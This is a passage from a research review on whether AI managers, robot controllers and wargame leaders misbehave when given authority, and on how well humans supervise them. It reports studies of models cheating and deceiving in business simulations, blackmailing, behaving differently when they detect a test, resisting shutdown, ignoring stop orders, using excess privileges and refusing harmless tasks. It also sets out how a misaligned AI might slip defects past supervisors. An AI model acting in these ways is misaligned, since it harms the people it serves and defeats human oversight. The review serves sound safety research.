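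Misconduct did not rise steadily as models improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models, and found no instances of their deception, but the model also made less money. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the old behaviour. If cheating raises profits, companies that choose an AI manager by its profits may end up with a worse-behaved one. A few models in one simulation can't establish that it does, and real fines and lawsuits would make cheating less profitable.

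### Chief executives and shopkeepers

Larger simulations suggest that models are still unreliable managers. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave each of 16 models $1 million and a simulated software company to run for 500 days. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. Each model had three attempts, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

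Only three models finished above $1 million in their best run: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI making decisions, earned $15.8 million. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for them in the simulator and kept the best. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies both went bankrupt around day 190.

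In *CEO Arena* (2026), Yan, Huo and colleagues had eight AI chief executives compete in one market. To measure each model's effect, they ran the same company in the same market conditions under a standard strategy and compared the results. Most models failed to break even on average, and a model could raise its own company's returns while making the whole market worse off. Human companies can do this too, but the finding supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry that competing AI systems could harm people even if each one serves its owner.

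Andon Labs has also tested an AI manager in real premises. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager, Mona, had a budget of $21,000 and could hire staff and order supplies. Mona arranged the electricity, internet and outdoor seating permits competently. But in less than a month it had spent more than $16,000, partly on setting up, and taken only $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects that it kept forgetting what it had already ordered.

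A San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna was also losing money in September 2026. Luna had made news the month before over the dismissal of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

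Poor results like these make a takeover by today's AI managers hard to imagine. They also give companies a reason not to hand over more authority yet, though that reason disappears once the models start making money.

### Does authority change what a model does?

Wider authority might make a model more likely to misbehave, or it might only make the same misbehaviour more damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model acts against its employer in 2 percent of serious disagreements. If it can only send emails and each incident costs $500, the expected loss is $10 per disagreement. If it can also make payments and each incident costs $50,000, the expected loss rises to $1,000, even though the model behaves as before. If the added authority also doubles the rate of incidents to 4 percent, the expected loss is $2,000.

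To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one model the same goals and disagreement each time and change only its access. Few experiments do this. The 2025 blackmail study kept access the same and changed the motive. In Project Vend, the model, the tools and the management all changed together, and a human checked every purchase. Mona had more freedom to spend than Claudius and wasted more money, but made similar kinds of mistakes. This is consistent with authority mainly increasing the damage, but the two systems used different models and ran different businesses.

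Pressure to meet targets can lead AI models to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models demanding targets that they could meet by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. Rates of rule-breaking ranged from zero to 62.8 percent, and most of the models broke rules at least a quarter of the time. Some later rated their own actions as unethical. Managers usually have targets, so making an AI a manager may put it under similar pressure while giving it more power.

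The most direct evidence about access comes from simpler tests. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice between tools with different levels of privilege, or authority over a system. The less powerful tools were always good enough for the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that in 544 scenarios of this type, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time.

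Agents were more likely to choose a tool with more privileges than they needed after a weaker tool had failed, even when the failure had nothing to do with the weaker tool's privileges. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool's privilege level made this less common, but often the agent only took longer to choose the more powerful tool. So if a company gives an agent more authority than it needs, the agent may well use it, though this looks more like an attempt to finish the task quickly than an attempt to gain power.

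Taking away an AI model's access doesn't always stop the behaviour. In one run of the third scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors about the exaggerated safety claim, but the company had blocked it from doing so. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. The block still helped, because the employee could have refused. People lose this protection when a company replaces its staff with machines.

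### Contrived scenarios and suspicious models

Anthropic itself called the scenario with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". Few real inboxes contain both a plan to replace the AI and proof of an affair, and such convenient clues practically prompt the model to use them. This is a good reason not to treat a 96 percent blackmail rate as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the claim that models are capable of such behaviour at all. If millions of copies of a model work in offices, some will meet unusual situations. The 2026 scenarios also depend less on coincidence, since founders do sometimes hide payments and managers overrule staff every day.

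A harder problem is that models may behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. What a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so later researchers changed models' internal workings. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 percent, so some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

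The effect of suspecting a test was less clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It secretly interfered with the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These proportions are too close, and the runs too few, to show that suspicion made a difference.

Knowing about a test could also make a model behave worse. The models in Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation, so their cheating may not show how they would treat real customers, just as people who cheat at board games don't usually commit fraud. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder replied that nobody has established that models separate simulation from reality as reliably as people do. Only days before Andon Labs published its results, Opus 5 had shown the lowest rate of deception among Anthropic's recent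 models in the company's own tests, so how often a model deceives evidently depends a great deal on the setting.

More realistic test scenarios may not stop models from suspecting a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, examines whether models can tell test scenarios from records of the institute's own staff using an AI coding agent. It notes that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't hold yet. A model put in charge of a large company today would be right to suspect a test. If a company later gave it that job for real, it might still suspect a test, and nobody knows whether that would make it more or less careful.

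## Experiments: AI models directing robots, vehicles and simulated wars

An AI's mistakes are more dangerous when it directs robots or armed forces than when it runs a shop, because they can kill people rather than just waste money. Researchers have tested whether general-purpose models can control machines, whether they carry out dangerous instructions, and how they behave as national leaders in simulated wars. The models often showed poor judgement or were too obedient, but they showed very little sign of pursuing goals of their own.

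### How a language model controls a machine

A robot's motors need new commands many times a second, faster than a large language model can answer, so engineers usually divide the work. The model receives images from the robot's camera and an instruction, such as "clear the table". It writes a plan in ordinary language, chooses the first step and calls a movement routine, such as "pick up" or "drive to". A separate fast controller, which may be conventional software or a smaller AI trained on robot movements, then turns the routine into motor commands. When the movement ends, the model receives new images and chooses the next step. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to the division in human thinking between slow deliberation and fast, automatic reactions.

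The language model makes few of the robot's movements but decides their purpose. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, with a fast controller. The controller supplied 85.6 percent of the steps unaltered, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4 percent. A misaligned planner could therefore misdirect a robot without being good at controlling its movements. If one model planned for thousands of robots, it would have influence over all of them.

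Some developers add safeguards below the planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes separate low-level systems that prevent collisions. These systems can stop an arm from hitting somebody, but they can't detect that a bottle the robot is holding contains bleach.

### Errands and robot arms

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, tested the planning half of the system separately. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot that was simple enough to need no second AI. The robot had six errands related to delivering butter, such as finding parcels, guessing which one contained the butter, and waiting until somebody had taken the butter. Six models attempted each errand five times. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, while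 three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95 percent.

No model noticed that the person who had asked for the butter was no longer at the desk. In one run, xAI's Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left for its charger six seconds later. During development, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, and steered it over the edge.

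General models have since begun to steer robot arms without a trained fast controller. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra choose every target position for a simulated two-armed robot, while ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. Astra's average success rate was 22.5 percent over 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, compared with 19.3 percent for the best of the 40 specialised systems on the same public ranking. Astra did well when a task depended on understanding. It succeeded in 60 percent of attempts at arranging numbers to make the largest one, while no specialised system reached 5 percent. But it succeeded in 2 percent of attempts at building a tower, compared with 79 percent for the best specialised system.

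In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, from single arms to flying machines, and tested eight AI agents on 456 of the harder ones. GPT-6 Astra was again the best, solving 34 percent of them when it had only the robot's sensors and usually could not start again. On 391 of these tasks, the researchers also let it read the exact state of the simulation and restart without limit, which raised its score from 30 to 77 percent. A real attempt to seize power would be more like the tests without this help, since an AI would have incomplete information and might get only one try.

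Vehicles pose a further problem because they keep moving while the controller computes its next command. Wang and colleagues ran 54 tasks, most of them time-critical, both with the simulation paused while the model computed and with it still running. Astra solved 23 tasks with the pause and 17 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. For now, a general model would probably do better at telling a specialised autopilot where to go than at flying the aircraft itself.

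None of these models could direct a robot army by steering each robot. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 percent on the test where Astra scored 22.5 percent, so the models' poor control of robots may not protect people for long.

### Dangerous instructions

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark and methods for writing "constitutions", lists of rules for robots to follow. The test consists of questions with text or images, some drawn from reports of real injuries. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains that a model's score is how often its verdict on safety matches a human one. The 2.0 version adds video and questions about physical constraints. A model that correctly identifies an action as dangerous can still carry it out.

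Models do worse on tests that require them to act. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several such tests set in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and models tested on it rejected only 5 to 10 percent of the hazardous instructions. AGENTSAFE has 1,350 hazardous tasks, and even models that were good at recognising what was in front of them refused almost none of them.

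*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven leading models refuse in text with what they refuse when they control a two-armed robot. One of the five dangerous instructions was to put a can, which held compressed air, on a burner. Another was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The models refused 73 percent of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18 to 25 percent of the time, depending on the type of control. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on a real robot.

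The models often failed to recognise objects, and two described the doll as a bag. In other cases, a model identified the objects but ignored what would happen to them. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels in 21 of 22 attempts at pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, and went ahead in 18. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll and stabbed it anyway. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stabbing a doll hurts nobody, but the model had always refused to do it in text. The doll task still drew more refusals than any other. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes the software for these trials, reports that four of six models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped object.

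*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested instructions that sound harmless but are dangerous to follow because of the robot's surroundings. In one task, a robot has to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt ran 11 such tasks on six models, for 11,480 runs including harmless versions. The models chose the dangerous action in 14 percent of runs when they only described what a robot should do, and in 47 percent when they controlled a simulated arm.

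The whole increase came from three models that anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rose from 2 to 80 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent with no clear trend, and two GPT models never exceeded 10 percent. But the GPT models were also too cautious and left between 19 and 28 percent of the harmless tasks unfinished, so a business might well replace such a robot with a more compliant one.

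The models had pointed out the danger beforehand in 73 percent of the unsafe runs, so ignorance explains little of this behavior. Before pouring bleach into acid, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that the mixture would give off chlorine gas and planned to mention this in its report afterwards. Models also gave in when the operator insisted. When it controlled the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the dangerous instruction immediately in 2 of 220 runs, and in 54 more after the operator pushed back. Across all the models, about three-quarters of such reversals came after reassurance that gave no new information about the danger.

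Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, but their results differ. Sun and colleagues found that it refused less when it controlled a robot, while Alt found it about as safe with a robot arm as in conversation. The studies used different tasks, controls and prompts, any of which could explain the difference, so neither result reliably predicts how a factory owner's own robots will behave. A model's skill is also a poor predictor of its safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, cites a drone-control benchmark on which models that were excellent at writing code often did badly on safety.

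### Nuclear crisis games

The first research on language models as wartime leaders used much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had several models play rival invented nations and scored their actions for escalation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

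The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

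On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally an accident made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the one the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

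In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or above | Threat of all-out attack or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
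| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every action at or above the tactical level, including threats of an all-out attack. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The models also had many chances to reach that level, since games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 10 percent chance of reaching it, at least one would do so in about 96 percent of games (1 − 0.9³¹).

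The models could choose from 30 actions, eight of which were concessions. No model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely worked, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, and then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait" and in one game threatened to destroy its opponent's cities. It was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. In one case, it had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

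GPT-5.2 reached tactical use in every game with a deadline and won six out of eight. It rarely reached tactical use in games without a deadline, and lost all of those it played against other models. Payne suggests that its training had taught it restraint that enough pressure could overcome. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

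The rules encouraged aggression, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. One of the two leaders also had a written profile describing him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so Gemini was partly playing a role when it talked about being unpredictable. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that any of them would be so aggressive under other rules.

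*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, mostly the threat. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have been imitating what people write about North Korea rather than showing a preference for nuclear war.

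Payne did not have people play his game, so nobody knows whether they would have been more careful. The closest comparison is an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), of language models and national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they had to act out a discussion among the players or simply state what the players would do.

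### Misjudgement, obedience and a model's own goals

A model may do something harmful because it misjudges the situation, obeys a harmful order, or pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Only the third cause bears directly on takeover, because the other two give the model no reason to seize power for itself.

Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If giving the model better information stops the behaviour, the model had probably misjudged the situation. If changing the order stops it, the model was probably obeying. If the model understands the situation and acts against its orders, it is more likely to have a goal of its own, although it may have misunderstood what people wanted.

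Both robot studies suggest that the models' failures came from obedience as well as misjudgement. Sun and colleagues repeated their simulated test after telling the models what the objects were, and the refusal rate stayed at about 18 percent. Misidentifying objects was therefore not the main problem, though the models may still have failed to work out the consequences. The models in Alt's study often described the consequences correctly and then followed the instruction.

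Payne's models lied often, but to the enemy and on behalf of the country they had to lead, as human players do in many games. This shows that they can deceive an opponent, which a takeover would probably require, but not that they would deceive the people they work for. The game gave the models no way to turn against their own governments, so it could not have revealed whether any of them would.

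Researchers have manipulated models into unsafe robot actions, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, which is another case of models doing what somebody wants. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot sometimes resisted shutdown. That comes closer to a model having a goal of its own, but a model might also resist because it is too determined to finish its task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some models resist in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models in a leading study could count as evidence against such resistance being widespread.

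Alarming statements from a model are even weaker evidence. While Sharrock and colleagues were developing Butter-Bench, the robot's battery ran low and its charger failed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of melodramatic text, including a claim that it had achieved consciousness and a quotation from the murderous computer in the film *2001*. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models. The model seems to have been behaving as AI systems do in stories, which Kutasov and colleagues also suspected in the blackmail tests.

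Obedience still matters indirectly to the risk of takeover, because an obedient robot would also obey a misaligned AI with authority over it. Training robots to refuse dangerous orders might help, but people also need robots to stop when told to. Neither Alt nor Sun and colleagues tested whether models that refuse dangerous orders more often are also more likely to refuse an order to stop.

### What a war without casualties can show

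Sun and colleagues checked a robot simulation against a real robot, using six models that chose the positions of the robot's grippers. The models refused 18 percent of 612 attempts on the real robot and 19 percent in simulation. The similar rates are reassuring, although the test on the real robot also took place in a laboratory, with a doll.

Some models suspected that they were being tested. Among runs with visible reasoning, Alt found signs of this in 19 percent of the dangerous tasks that required a single answer and 6 percent of those that involved continuous control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But suspicion does not always make a model cautious. In the run with the bleach, the model guessed that it was being tested, decided that it was probably supposed to pour the bleach, and did so.

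Nobody can check the results of a nuclear wargame against a real nuclear war. A real leader would have advisers and allies, and would depend on officers to carry out orders. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As models enter military planning, they are more likely to influence such a decision through advice than to make it. A model that gives different advice when asked the same question again could do harm even if it has no goals of its own.

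Like the blackmail tests, the games cannot show how common a behaviour would be, but they can show which conditions trigger it. If Payne had run only the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 would have looked almost peaceful, and a general who saw only those results might have trusted it with too much authority. Researchers could also test something closer to takeover by ordering a model that is winning a wargame to hand its forces back to a human commander, and recording whether it does.

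## Studies of people: supervisors, officials and surveyed experts

An AI in charge of money or machines is less dangerous if people notice its bad decisions and can overrule them. Governments that require human judgement over the use of weapons rely on people to do both. In experiments, supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, although some do much better than others.

### Trusting the machine too much

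Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead a pilot to follow a faulty instruction despite evidence that it is wrong (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to trust it, and it can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

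In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) studied automation bias in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the wing and tail shapes of pictured aircraft to decide whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with time limits of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

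Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the people least familiar with AI changed their answers 19 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 29 percent among people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

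These figures count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on advice rather than bias. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, close to the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The effect of familiarity is more worrying, because a manager who has taken a short course on AI may trust it more than one who has taken none. But the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so something else about the moderately familiar group could explain the difference.

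### Cadets who resisted bad advice

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group.

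Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets changed their answers more often for a thoroughly tested adviser (8.5 percent of the time) than for one still in training (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

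So people can supervise an AI without simply deferring to it. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helped, but could not establish this. The cadets answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and only 45 percent of those invited took part. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent, and the statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for that advantage.

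Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed roughly matches the expected total of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier research and found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how careless professional supervisors are.

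But a good AI may be harder to supervise than a mediocre one. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. An AI that a company trusts with its accounts would be right nearly every time, so its supervisors would get little practice at disagreeing with it.

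### Checking an agent's finished work

The cadets had already formed an opinion when the advice arrived, but people who supervise AI agents usually see only finished work and have no answer of their own to compare it with. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

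Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skilled programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but regular use of AI agents made no difference. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, almost twice as long as people who missed one.

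Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without feedback. The benefit of seeing the agent fail may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, it would help an AI that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity, because its supervisors would see no failures to keep them alert.

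If supervisors had a 39 percent chance of noticing each defect, and the chances were independent, a misaligned AI that had to plant five defects would get them all through only about 8 percent of the time (0.61⁵). But the tasks varied greatly, and participants fixed only 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest one. An AI that knew which mistakes people overlook could choose five of that kind and succeed about two-thirds of the time (0.92⁵). Supervisors who did find a defect might also mistake it for an ordinary bug, fix it and keep using the agent.

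*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because the agents' actions can be harmful or irreversible and checking finished work does not reliably catch their errors.

Even a supervisor who notices a problem in time may be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, treats noticing and intervening as separate problems. An agent from Lovable, a company whose AI builds apps, wrote a login guard that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. In another case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk and carried on even though the user noticed and repeatedly told it to stop. That user needed a reliable way to cut off the agent's access, which training in scepticism would not have provided.

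### Officials in the Robot Insurgency exercise

If supervisors fail to stop an AI, governments may have to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND crisis exercise. RAND designed each two-hour run for 10 to 16 people, who played the senior officials advising the US president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

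The participants first learned of a fictional cyberattack that had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computers and had begun taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

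Participants in RAND's scenario most wanted a way to find out quickly who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once. A misaligned AI could therefore gain a great deal by making its attack look like China's, though RAND's scenario did not include such a deception.

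The participants also lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly. They needed to know what it could do, whether the attack was an accident and how to counter it. Many pointed out that most people with the skills to do this work for private companies, so the government might have to arrange a partnership with AI laboratories in advance.

The participants also had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. The government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into robots, since an AI that had taken over a robot's software might ignore a command to stop. Shutting down infrastructure could do great harm, so participants also wanted backup systems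 for services such as food supply, finance and health care.

Some measures seemed worthwhile whoever the attacker was, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

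Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. RAND wrote the attack into the scenario, and nobody had to explain how the agents escaped or broke into so many kinds of machine, so the exercise is not evidence that such an attack is likely or even feasible. It can reveal gaps in preparation, such as the lack of a shutdown plan, and Smith and colleagues present it as a way to find out what officials would need to know and have ready.

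The AI agents in the story had hacked the machines rather than received authority over them. If companies had put the AI in charge openly, officials would know better where to find it. But the companies might have no other way to run their vehicles or power stations, so shutting the AI down would be more disruptive.

### What experts think could go wrong

Surveys of experts can at least provide probabilities, though only as opinions. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to have caused it:

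- one hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's book;
- many AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking bring about a catastrophe once they are capable enough, as in the second half of Christiano's essay;
- AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some of their influence, as in the first half of the essay;
- humans fight a war that AI has made worse;
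- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. The researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50 percent, so even specialists in AI safety thought that about half of the danger lay elsewhere. Respondents had to assume that a catastrophe would happen, so these figures don't measure how likely one is.

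A much newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, does estimate those chances. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, they estimated how likely it was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if nobody took further precautions and then if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

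| Risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks using AI | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

One of the 24 risk categories was people losing control over their lives by delegating key decisions to AI. The experts put all 24 risks above 5 percent, even with precautions.

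The 17 percent for misaligned AI covers catastrophes well short of takeover. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an equally grave harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A misaligned trading system that caused a large enough crash would qualify. Forecasting tournaments that required about 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of the gap may also come from who was asked, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The experts answered before the Hugging Face incident, which might have changed some of their estimates.

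Neither survey asked how much the risk depends on putting AI in charge of companies, vehicles or weapons. Researchers could ask experts to compare two futures with equally capable AI, one where AI holds such positions and one where it does not. The 2025 panel came closest by rating how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, with information, finance and national security rated highest. One expert said the most vulnerable sectors were those where AI was "deeply embedded in critical decision-making". But the panel's definition of vulnerability covered any exposure to harm, so a bank that gave AI no authority could still rate as highly vulnerable because criminals might use AI to rob it.

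## Observation: what companies have handed to AI

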